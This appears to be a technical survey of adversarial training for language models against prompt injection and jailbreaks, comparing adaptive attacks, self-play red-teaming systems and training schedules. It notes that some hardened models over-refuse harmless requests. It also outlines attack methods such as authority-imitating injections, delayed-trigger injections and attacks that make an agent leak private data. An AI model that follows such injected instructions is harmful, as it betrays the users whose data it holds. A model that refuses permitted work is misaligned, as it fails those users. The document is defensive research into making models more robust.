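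Continuous training still worked very well against the older attacks but hardly at all against inpainting. Hu and colleagues argue that it protects against inputs close to the requests in the training list, while inpainting produces natural requests far from any on the list. A model trained on 1,600 saved inpainting prompts resisted inpainting fairly well but failed against Best-of-N. Only the model trained both ways did well against every attack, but because its training included inpainting prompts, its 32% doesn't show how well it resists attacks left out of its training.

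The older successes also look less impressive given the XSTest column. Continuous training cut compliance on XSTest by about 20 points, so the model had become more reluctant to answer in general as well as harder to attack.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences, as described earlier. Only three of them changed how the defender was trained. The other nine added a prompt, a separate filter or a hidden check to an existing model.

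| Kind of defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Trained defenders | Circuit Breakers 100%; Meta-SecAlign 96%; StruQ, every case tested |
| Prompts | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%; RPO 96% to 98% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, above 90%; PIGuard 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, every case tested; MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

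The trained defences did no better than the others. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning beat StruQ and Circuit Breakers, which steers a model's internal representations of harmful content towards refusal. A search attack beat Meta-SecAlign in AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Meta-SecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2%. Many of the attacks on the defences trained against prompt injection worked by imitating instructions from a higher authority than the user.

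Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed or weak set of attacks doesn't generalise, and that only attacks optimised during training produce real robustness. They add that existing attack datasets are very limited, which makes overfitting likely. The re-tests are consistent with that explanation but can't establish it, because the new attacks were not only stronger than the old ones but also adapted to the defender and often of a different type.

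Chen and colleagues supply a missing comparison by running the adaptive attack on an undefended model too. They applied the Meta-SecAlign method to Qwen3.6-27B, a newer open model. This lowered the success rate of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks from 26.9% to 2.2%. Under an adaptive search with up to 800 attempts per case, the success rate fell only from 81.3% to 78.8%, a difference of two cases out of 80. Nearly all the benefit was therefore specific to the ready-made attacks.

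The measured robustness of Meta-SecAlign also depends heavily on the attacker. *PISmith* (2026) reports that three search attacks against the 8-billion-parameter version had average success rates of 11% to 21% on a single attempt. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning on 100 examples reached 87% on a single attempt and 100% within ten, including on 12 benchmarks it had not trained on. An evaluator who used only the search attacks would have thought the defence worked reasonably well.

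### Gemini before and after adversarial fine-tuning

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google trained a much larger model on a better collection of attacks. The developers generated varied conversations in which Gemini uses tools and has access to private information. They then ran three automated attacks and used the results to seed a fourth, which produced many thousands of successful injections. To get correct responses for training, they gave Gemini an extra warning about private data and kept the responses in which it ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used reinforcement learning.

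In a replay of 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attacks succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. A second test ran the attacks afresh against each model. For each attack, the success rate in this test is the share of unfamiliar conversations in which its best injection gets the model to send the user's passport number to the attacker.

| Task and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
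|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average reduction is 47 points, a real improvement but far less than the replayed attacks suggested. Google's researchers say that without the adaptive tests they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. Beam search, which builds a string of random tokens, almost stopped working. TAP and Actor Critic, which write ordinary language, remained effective. Training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain why TAP weakened so little on the calendar. Actor Critic, however, weakened more on the calendar than on email.

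These figures don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many other ways. Google suggests that Gemini 2.5's greater capability made it easier to attack with natural language. Some of the drop from 92% to 18% might also have occurred without adversarial training, because attacks tuned to one model often work less well on another. A comparison with a version of Gemini 2.5 that lacked the training would have shown the training's effect, but Google doesn't report one.

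Saved attacks are still worth including in tests. When Google's researchers added eight other defences to Gemini 2.0, saved attacks did better than new adaptive ones in 8 of 24 combinations. The researchers suspect that some defences disrupt the attacker's search without removing the weakness, so an attack prepared on the undefended model still works.

### Stronger attacks in the collection

Meta-SecAlign's failures might come from training on a fixed collection of attacks, or just from those attacks being weak. Chen and colleagues' main experiment helps to separate these explanations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B while another language model attacked it, using PAIR to make 240 attempts on each training example and keeping the best. They then trained Qwen3.6-27B on the same attacks, unchanged. Qwen's collection was therefore fixed, and had been optimised against a different and much smaller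 model.

They tested Qwen with a genetic search, TAP and the *PISmith* attacker, which they trained separately against each defender. They allowed the two searches 800 attempts per case and the trained attacker ten.

| Training of Qwen3.6-27B | Genetic search | TAP | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Template attacks (Meta-SecAlign) | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Saved PAIR attacks, same loss | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
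| Saved PAIR attacks, new loss | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

A fixed collection of attacks can protect substantially against adaptive attacks if the attacks in it are strong. Here the defender withstood most of the learned attacks, even though they may well fall outside the distribution of any fixed attack set, as *Learning to Inject* (2026) argues.

The loss mattered as well as the attacks. The denominator in the DPO formula above keeps the defender close to the undefended model's behavior on injected inputs, and that model tends to obey the injection. Chen and colleagues replace x_inj in the denominator with the clean input, so the defender instead stays close to the undefended model's behavior when there is no attack. Some of the apparent overfitting to weak attacks therefore came from a training objective that limited how much the defender could improve.

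Chen and colleagues also compared two versions of Qwen trained with SecOPD, another group's method. One used the method's original dataset and the other used the stronger injections, with nothing else changed. The stronger injections reduced the success rate of the genetic search from 86.7% to 34.4%. On DTaP, a benchmark of fixed but strong attacks on agents, the success rate fell from 48.4% to 15.5%.

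Training on attacks generated as the model learns may still protect it better than training on saved ones. *MixAT* (2025) compared the two on Zephyr 7B. At least one attack succeeded on 25% of requests after training on saved attacks and on 15% after training on new ones. The test was small, though, and the difference is probably four requests out of 40.

Chen and colleagues also checked for over-refusal. On AgentDyn, where an agent has to act on what it finds in the data, the hardened Qwen completed 71.7% of harmless tasks, the same as the undefended model. Claude Opus 5.0, which Anthropic has promoted for its resistance to injection, completed 70.0%, and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Many of the Claude model's failures were unnecessary refusals, so its low attack success rates may partly reflect caution.

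PAIR, TAP and the genetic search all have a language model refine its attacks, so the tests are limited by the resemblance of two of the three test attacks to the training attack. Resistance did extend to instructions written on images, which were absent from training. Adaptive image attacks never succeeded in up to 1,600 attempts, while their success rates against Meta-SecAlign were 77% to 100%. Most of the text attacks that still work present the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the model also finished what the user had asked for, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

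### Do real attackers work this hard?

Developers can reply that adaptive tests assume an unrealistic attacker. Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attacker a large amount of computing power. Chen and colleagues' attacker knows the user's request and the surrounding data, and gets 800 attempts at each case. Someone who plants an injection in an email usually knows neither and may get only one attempt. A 96% success rate in the laboratory therefore doesn't predict how often real attacks will work.

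Robustness also depends on how much access an attacker has to the model. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that earlier researchers reached a 100% success rate against both released Circuit Breakers models by modifying an attack on embeddings. This result is important for open models, which anyone can download, but it is weak evidence about models that outsiders can reach only through a chat window.

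The reply is much weaker on the resources an attack needs. Google's attackers did not know the user's private data and had to find one injection that worked across many conversations, yet a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. TAP needed 2,160 queries to reach its 94.6% against Gemini 2.5. The *PISmith* attacker did all its training in advance and then usually needed only one attempt.

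An ordinary attacker can exploit some gaps in a model's defenses by copying a fixed attack, without searching for a new one. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested fixed injections that lie dormant until a later message from the user triggers them. The 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, which had been trained only on single exchanges, stopped every immediate injection in the test, but 11.8% of the delayed ones succeeded, all of them at the later message.

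The reply is stronger when training makes attacks noticeably more expensive. On AgentDojo, the average successful attack on Chen and colleagues' hardened Qwen took 227 queries and cost $34.90, up from 109 queries and $5.92 without their training. The new average comes from only seven successful attacks. An extra $29 might discourage someone trying to rob a single user, especially if the provider also limits queries. It would hardly matter to an attacker whose injection works on thousands of users, which is why Google tests for injections that carry over from one conversation to another.

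## Language models trained against attackers that keep learning

Once a defender resists every attack in a fixed collection, more training on that collection barely improves it. If the attacker learns too, it has to find new attacks whenever the defender improves, so training stays difficult. Language-model researchers call this self-play.

### One round of self-play

Wallace and colleagues describe the procedure behind GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. Take a defender that summarises a user's inbox. One round goes like this:

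1. The training system samples a task, such as this one, and picks a defender to attack.
2. It chooses where the attacker may write, say in the body of one email. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send a private file to a stranger.
3. The attacker drafts an email, tries it on the defender, reads what the defender did and revises the draft. It then submits a final version.
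4. A checker confirms that the attacker changed only that email and kept to any other rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The defender reads the inbox, including the final email, and carries on with its task.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the defender sends the file. The defender earns one if it ignores the injection and writes a proper summary.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

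Steps 4 and 6 rule out some easy ways to win. Without the check, the attacker could win by rewriting the whole inbox or breaking the tool that reads it, much as one Go attacker learned to drag its games out to the move limit. If the defender got no reward for the summary, it could learn to do nothing.

### Self-RedTeam and its theorem

Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, applies self-play to jailbreaks, with a single language model playing both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model rewrites a request once, without testing the new version first. It disguises harmful requests and makes harmless ones look suspicious. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.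 The attacker is rewarded when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request.

The method comes with a theorem about a simplified, zero-sum version of this game. The attacker sends a prompt, the defender replies, and the judge scores the prompt and reply together. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. By the theorem, if the attacker and defender are at a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely, including prompts the attacker never sends.

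The proof is short. Suppose d\* gave an unsafe reply to some prompt y₀. An attacker that always sent y₀ would hold the defender's average score to −1. At equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching, so a\* must already hold the defender to −1. But a defender that refused everything would score at least 0 against a\*:

$$u(d^*,a^*)\;\le\;u(d^*,y_0)=-1\;<\;0\;\le\;u(d_{\text{refuse}},a^*)$$

The defender could therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

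The theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the judge gave a score of at least 0. The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, but language models usually sample their replies. If the value of the game is 0, a defender that samples could give an unsafe reply scoring -1 to some prompt half the time and a reply scoring 1 the other half. Its average score on that prompt would be 0, so the attacker would gain nothing by sending it, and the two could still be at equilibrium.

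The theorem's most awkward assumption is that the defender can refuse every prompt. In training, the defender loses reward for refusing harmless requests, and the attacker has to produce some harmless prompts. *Chasing Moving Targets* treats these rules as limits on each side's strategies and concludes that the theorem holds unchanged. But the proof relies on an attacker that always sends the same prompt and a defender that refuses every prompt, and the new limits can exclude both. A repaired proof would need a defender that can refuse harmful prompts without refusing harmless ones, which is what the training is meant to produce.

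### Three other designs

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, changed two features of Self-RedTeam. They trained the attacker and the defender as separate models, because a model that can write harmful attacks on request is itself unsafe. They also dropped the zero-sum reward, which lets an attacker win by making the defender produce gibberish. In their game, AdvGame, the attacker has to get the defender to give a real answer to a harmful request or sidestep a harmless one. Their judge picks the better of two responses instead of scoring each separately, because they expect comparisons to be harder for models to exploit.

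*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a training method developed at Microsoft. The attacker first trains alone against a fixed target. The attacker and defender then take turns learning, with ten updates each. The attacker also earns rewards for writing coherent prompts that stick to the assigned goal, so it gets some feedback even when its attacks fail.

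In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) train the judge along with the attacker and defender. The judge learns to distinguish harmful answers, plain refusals, and safe, helpful answers, and the defender gets the highest reward for the last kind. The attacker faces several defenders at once and loses reward if its prompts resemble ones that worked before. On a test set that Tan and colleagues built, a judge with 14 billion parameters finished at 98.2% accuracy, but one with 4 billion reached only 56.2%, so it would have given the other two models many wrong rewards.

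### Why attackers become repetitive

Reinforcement learning makes whatever earned a reward more likely. If one trick nearly always works against a fixed defender, the attacker has no incentive to find another. When the defender learns too, that trick stops working, and the attacker has to find a different one.

In the Self-RedTeam experiments, 86.3% of the attacker's attacks used the same tactic when only the attacker learned. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6. The attacker that trained alone also drifted away from the requests it was supposed to disguise, and self-play largely prevented this.

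Tan and colleagues tested how a defender that keeps learning and a penalty for repetition each affect the attacker. They scored the variety of the attacker's prompts, with higher scores meaning more variety, and measured the attacker's success against a weak model and a more robust one.

| Attacker's training | Variety | Success against Nemotron Nano 8B (weak) | Success against Llama 3.1 8B (robust) |
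|---|---|---|---|
| Learning defender and repetition penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Learning defender only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Repetition penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The least varied attacker did best against the weak model and worst against the robust one. It had overfitted to easy targets, just as a defender can overfit to an easy attacker. Training against a defender that also learned increased the variety of attacks far more than the penalty did. (The paper's text gives the last figure in the table as 2.8%, probably copied by mistake from the row above.)

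One learning defender may still not be enough to produce varied attacks. In OpenAI's early self-play runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that adding defenders with different strengths made the attacker probe each one for its own weaknesses. When they trained only the attacker, it became better at beating the defender it trained against and worse against others.

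An invented example shows why it helps to train an attacker against several defenders, and why the attacker needs to query them. Suppose trick A works 60% of the time on each of two defenders. Trick B works 90% of the time on the first defender and never on the second, and trick C does the reverse. An attacker trained only on the first defender will always use B. If it trains on both but can't tell which it is facing, it does best with A, since B and C each average 45%. It learns to use both B and C only if it trains on both defenders and can query the one it is facing before choosing a trick.

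In one early GPT-Red run, the attacker trained against nine frozen defenders, and the attacks it found against one did not always work on the others. Since none of the defenders was learning, the variety in its attacks came from training against different defenders.

Bullwinkel and colleagues had less success in keeping their attacker varied. It ended up using only a few ways of framing its requests, and two methods that encourage more random wording did not help, because the attacker changed its words but kept its strategy. They suspect this lack of variety is why their defenders still failed on about a quarter of the role-play jailbreaks in DAN, a collection of human-written prompts.

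A narrow attacker can still be effective against many models. Bullwinkel and colleagues' best attacker, trained only against GPT-4.1, succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests against three models it had not been trained against. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, also found that attackers trained against a fixed target got better at goals left out of their training. A narrow attacker is useful for finding out whether a model has a weakness, but it is less useful for training, because a defender that has learned to resist its usual framing has little more to learn from it.

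### What a learning attacker adds for the defender

Two of these groups compared defenders trained against a learning attacker with defenders trained on attacks from a fixed source. The fixed source was a saved dataset in Self-RedTeam and, in AdvGame, an attacker that had learned to format prompts correctly but not to make them work. The table shows how often disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded against each defender. None of the defenders had trained on the disguised versions.

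| Defender | Before training | Fixed source of attacks | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, Self-RedTeam | 74.2% | 51.4% | 27.2% |
| Same, with extra training on conversation | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |

The learning attacker helped in every row, though the benefit was smaller on some other tests. With the extra conversation training, the two Self-RedTeam defenders did equally well on DAN. Most users would want the version with that training, because the version without it became much worse at ordinary conversation. In AdvGame, other choices mattered more than whether the attacker learned. When Paulus and colleagues made the judge score each response separately, the success rate rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. When they generated the training examples with the latest version of each model, instead of a running average of recent versions,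 it rose to 49.5%.

OpenAI trained one of the smaller GPT-5 models to follow a developer's rules even when a user tries to override them. It compared training against three attackers: a frozen language model instructed to write attacks, the same kind of frozen model that could also query the defender, and an attacker that learned. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust to held-out direct injections. Queries did make a frozen attacker stronger in a separate test, where one that could try an attack, see the result and revise it succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

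These comparisons don't show that the attacker's learning itself helps the defender, because an attacker that learns also ends up stronger. To separate the two effects, researchers could freeze the attacker at the end of self-play and train a fresh defender against that frozen copy. If the fresh defender did as well as the original, developers could train one strong attacker and reuse it. Saved PAIR attacks worked well in training Qwen3.6, which suggests that the attacker's strength accounts for a good part of the benefit.

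The AdvGRPO experiments also suggest that the attacker's strength matters. When the attacker had no head start in training, the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, although three runs per version are too few to be confident in such noisy results. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones, so if both models start untrained, the defender soon wins nearly every time and has little left to learn.

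They also trained the same defender against attackers of two sizes. Training against the larger attacker reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak to 21.2%, compared with 31.7% for the smaller one. But the defender trained against the larger attacker also answered only 88.8% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 95.6% for the other, so some of its extra robustness probably came from greater caution.

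### New attackers against the finished defenders

Paulus and colleagues ran three standard search attacks against the original model, its Self-RedTeam version, and their own finished defender. They also tested AdvGame's own attacker, giving it ten attempts per request. The figures are for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
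| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

The AdvGame defender resisted PAIR and TAP, which were not part of its training, about as well as it resisted the attacker it had trained with. This is good evidence that it learned more than how to resist that one attacker. It did worse against GCG's random-looking strings, with a robustness gap of 14 points. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately limited training to natural language. Their Llama defender was similarly robust, but it answered only 69.9% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 98.8% before training.

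Self-RedTeam has a larger gap for attacks spread over several messages, because the many different attacks it produced in self-play were all single messages. For the 14-billion-parameter model, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, but the success rate of X-Teaming, which plans a whole conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%.

PAIR, TAP and GCG adapt each attack to the defender, but their search methods don't improve from one attack to the next. Training a new attacker against the finished defender, as the Go researchers did, would be a stricter test.

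### GPT-Red

OpenAI has run self-play on a far larger scale. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends this to many kinds of task. OpenAI says it built GPT-Red because its existing red-teaming methods could not keep up with its models and because those models had saturated the common robustness tests.

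GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a group of OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI made most of the training tasks from ordinary ones, such as searching the web, reading email or writing code, by letting the attacker alter one tool result or a few unimportant files. The conditions favor the attacker. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will replace, can make a limited number of queries, and sometimes sees everything the defender did in response.

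In the smaller self-play experiments, the attacker's success dropped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Wallace and colleagues tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones, whichever defender they faced. The attacker was therefore improving instead of cycling through old strategies.

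GPT-Red also works on tasks outside its training. OpenAI gave it a simulation of an AI agent that runs an office vending machine, then let it attack the real agent. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. On ten held-out tasks about stealing data, it found about as many easy attacks as an untrained GPT-5.5 and more of the hard ones.

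### Training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and one of its experiments comes close to testing whether defenders overfit to the strength of their red teams. The researchers measured how often each of a set of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded over several trials against a defender. They trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half and tested it on the more successful half.

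They also tested GPT-5.6 on situations left out of its robustness training. They held out one dataset in each training area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, where the model uses many tools to work on software.

During training, the share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50% on all of these tests and reached 89% on the best one. Training on weaker attacks therefore helped against stronger ones, and training in some areas helped in another. This is the best published evidence of such transfer in a leading model. However, close to half of the attacks may still have worked on the hardest test, although grading errors account for some of the failures.

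The size of the transfer is hard to judge. Wallace and colleagues don't report how well GPT-5.6 resisted fresh attacks from the weaker half, so nobody can calculate the robustness gap. They also don't compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained on a random half of the attacks. If that version resisted 95% of the strong attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 60%, training on weak attacks would have left the model much less robust to strong ones. If both versions resisted the same share, the strength of the training attacks would hardly have mattered.

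The two halves may also differ less than they seem to, because some attacks end up in the stronger half by luck. If every attack had the same 50% chance of success and the researchers tried each one four times, the half with the better results would average 69% success and the other half 31%. More trials would reduce this effect. Some attacks may also have succeeded more often because their task was easier to attack, not because they were better attacks.

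One attacker produced both halves with the same training and tools. Even if the difference is real, the stronger half contains only that attacker's better results, and it doesn't show what an attacker with ten times the compute or a different method would find. The test is good evidence against the narrowest kind of overfitting, in which a defender resists only attacks as weak as those it has seen, but it provides little evidence about attackers stronger than GPT-Red.

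### GPT-Red against the finished model

In another test, GPT-Red wrote new attacks against each recent model, in scenarios based on a 2025 public red-teaming competition. It could query the model and revise its attacks. Its success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6.

This test is adaptive because GPT-Red could respond to what GPT-5.6 did. But GPT-Red's parameters stayed fixed, and it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The result therefore shows how well GPT-5.6 resists an attacker it had already trained against. A low attack success rate in this test is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The Go program from the nine rounds also beat the attackers it had trained against, but it lost to newly trained ones when it used little search.

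Wallace and colleagues do not report training any attacker further against the finished GPT-5.6. OpenAI could test for overfitting by continuing GPT-Red's training against the frozen GPT-5.6. If GPT-Red's success rate stayed low after a long run, GPT-5.6 would have learned something general, but if the rate soon returned to the level GPT-Red reached against GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 would have overfitted to one version of GPT-Red.

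The 4% figure is also an average over attempts, so the share of tasks on which GPT-Red eventually succeeds could be higher.

The largest improvement was on direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. These were saved attacks from an earlier attacker that specialised in this technique. GPT-Red uses it too, so GPT-5.6 had very likely trained on similar attacks. The two models are also several releases apart and differ in much besides adversarial training. A comparison with GPT-5.5 is fairer, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's benchmark for direct injections. OpenAI had used forerunners of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2, so this figure measures only the latest improvement, not the whole effect of self-play.

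Wallace and colleagues say they also measured over-refusal in GPT-5.6 but don't publish the result. The defender's reward for finishing its original task should discourage unnecessary refusals.

### Human attackers

For comparison, the attackers in the 2025 competition were people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. In each of 41 scenarios, the participant controlled part of one document, message or web page that the agent would read. In nearly all of them, the attack had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in its final reply.

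Participants successfully attacked every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies, so a model that resists its own company's red team may still have a weakness that many models share.

A rate of 0.5% still means one success in every 200 attempts, and many of the attempts were early drafts. For every model, successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. The competition gave them more information than a real attacker would normally have, but it allowed only one message per attack. Most of the models ran with their reasoning turned off, which may have made them easier or harder to fool.

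OpenAI used the same scenarios to compare GPT-Red, GPT-5.5 and human participants as attackers against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without querying the defender, and better when it could query. GPT-Red did best. A red team like GPT-Red can therefore be stronger than several hundred motivated people, at least in scenarios that someone has already set up.

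GPT-5.6 resisted all of the competition's human attacks when OpenAI replayed them, and the one apparent success was a grading error. But people had written those attacks against older models, and Google's tests on Gemini showed how much replays can overstate a model's robustness. The competition's success rates don't measure how well GPT-5.6 resists people attacking it directly, because it was not among the 13 models. New participants who could query GPT-5.6 would be a much harder test than the replay. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people might also try scenarios and types of attack that GPT-Red's attacks never covered.

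## Choosing the order, mix and strength of training attacks

An attacker can be too weak or too strong to train a defender well, and the right strength changes as the defender improves. Developers must also choose which old attacks to keep, how many ordinary tasks to mix in, and how much of their budget to spend on finding attacks. Few experiments on language models vary one of these choices at a time. As a result, some of the best evidence comes from image classifiers and control systems, and some of the answers are only inferences.

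### Attacks that always win or always fail

Bullwinkel and colleagues train both models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes G attempts at the same task and training compares their rewards. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its weight in the update is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive weight more likely and those with a negative weight less likely. If all G attempts earn the same reward, there is nothing to compare and the group teaches the model nothing.

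Suppose an attack has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, independently, and the reward records only whether the defender resisted. All G attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group is

$$P(\text{mixed})=1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}$$

| Attack success rate p | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
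| 2% | 14.9% | 72.6% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | almost 100% |
| 98% | 14.9% | 72.6% |

With eight attempts per group, an attack that works 2% or 98% of the time wastes about 85% of the groups, while one that works half the time wastes fewer than 1%. Larger groups are more often mixed, but they require proportionally more attempts. For G = 2 the formula reduces to 2p(1 − p), which has the same shape as the weighting that steered AlphaStar's exploiters towards evenly matched opponents.

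The attack success rate on each task matters here, not the average across tasks. If attacks always succeed on half the tasks and never on the other half, the average is 50%, which looks ideal, but no group contains both successes and failures.

This calculation applies only to training that compares attempts within a group. Exact ties are rarer if the judge gives scores between 0 and 1, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' judge does. But when the scores are nearly equal, dividing by a small σ can turn the judge's random errors into large updates.

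A defender trained on written correct responses can also learn from attacks that always win, because the responses show it what it should have done. Google trained Gemini this way, using an extra warning to obtain the correct responses. Dropping these attacks because the defender can't learn from them through GRPO would be a mistake, since they reveal its worst weaknesses. A sensible approach, though an untested inference, is to train on correct responses until the defender sometimes resists such an attack, then switch to reinforcement learning.

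### Starting with weaker attacks on images

In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) tried to match the attack's strength to the image classifier's, because they suspected that classifiers overfit to a strong attack if they face it from the start. They trained first on unaltered images, then used PGD with one step, two steps and so on, adding a step whenever accuracy on held-out images had not improved for ten passes through the data.

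This schedule shortened training but did not make the classifier more robust, because the classifier lost its resistance to weaker attacks as it trained on stronger ones. Cai and colleagues therefore filled each batch with equal numbers of examples from every strength used so far. They also rounded each colour value to one of 16 levels before passing the image to the classifier. They reported that, with both changes, accuracy under the worst attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 46.2% to 69.3%.

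Later tests of the curriculum were much less favourable. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021), which first appeared at a conference in 2019, compared it with standard PGD training and with the paper's own method, dynamic training. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) added friendly adversarial training to the same comparison. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column shows accuracy against C&W, an attack that maximises a different measure of error.

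| Training | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Curriculum | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| Dynamic | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| Friendly | 89.3% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| Friendly, larger changes in training | 87.0% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

The curriculum made almost no difference under PGD and lost 4.5 points under C&W. The description of the re-test includes the growing number of steps but not the rounding, so the rounding may explain much of the original gain. However, Cai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rounding alone is easy to defeat.

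Dynamic training measures strength by how much further the attack could still raise the loss, judging from the slope at the altered image x:

$$c(x)=\max_{x'}\;\langle x'-x,\;\nabla_x L\rangle$$

where x′ is any other permitted version of the image. If c is zero, the attack has reached a peak. The number of steps is a poor substitute, because the same number leaves some images close to a peak and others far from one. Dynamic training stops the attack early at first and lets it get closer to the peak as training goes on. In a separate experiment, using the one-step attack for the first 20 of 120 passes and PGD for the rest gave a more robust classifier than using PGD throughout. Training on the one-step attack to the end can cause catastrophic overfitting, so a weak attack may help at the start and do harm later.

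Friendly adversarial training stops PGD as soon as the classifier gets the image wrong, or up to three steps later. This takes few steps early in training and more as the classifier improves, so the difficulty rises without a schedule. Stopping early also prevents a failure caused by overly strong attacks. When the permitted changes exceeded about 15 of the 255 colour levels, standard adversarial training mixed up examples from different classes inside the network, and robustness dropped sharply. Friendly training kept working with larger changes.

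However, friendly training hardly improved on well-tuned alternatives. *RobustBench* (2020) tested published classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The friendly classifier scored 53.5%, compared with 53.1% for TRADES, an established training method, and 53.4% for a larger network whose developers had stopped training at the best point. Image research therefore suggests that using easier attacks early on saves computation and sometimes protects ordinary accuracy, but does not reliably add robustness.

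### Schedules for language models

For language models, the best evidence on order seems to support the opposite approach. As described earlier, Bullwinkel and colleagues got better defenders when the attacker had a head start. Without the head start, attack success also rose from 22.9% to 29.4% on DAN, and results on WildJailbreak varied about three times as much between runs. The defender answered nearly the same share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests in both cases, so the head start did not work by making the defender refuse more.

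The learning-signal calculation may explain why the two fields disagree. In both, the aim is an attacker that wins some of the time. An untrained image classifier loses to almost any attack, so it learns more from a weaker one. A chat model has usually had safety training already and resists most clumsy attacks, so the attacker has to improve before it wins often enough. Howe and colleagues followed the same logic when they raised the number of GCG steps as their defenders improved, though they didn't compare that schedule with a fixed one.

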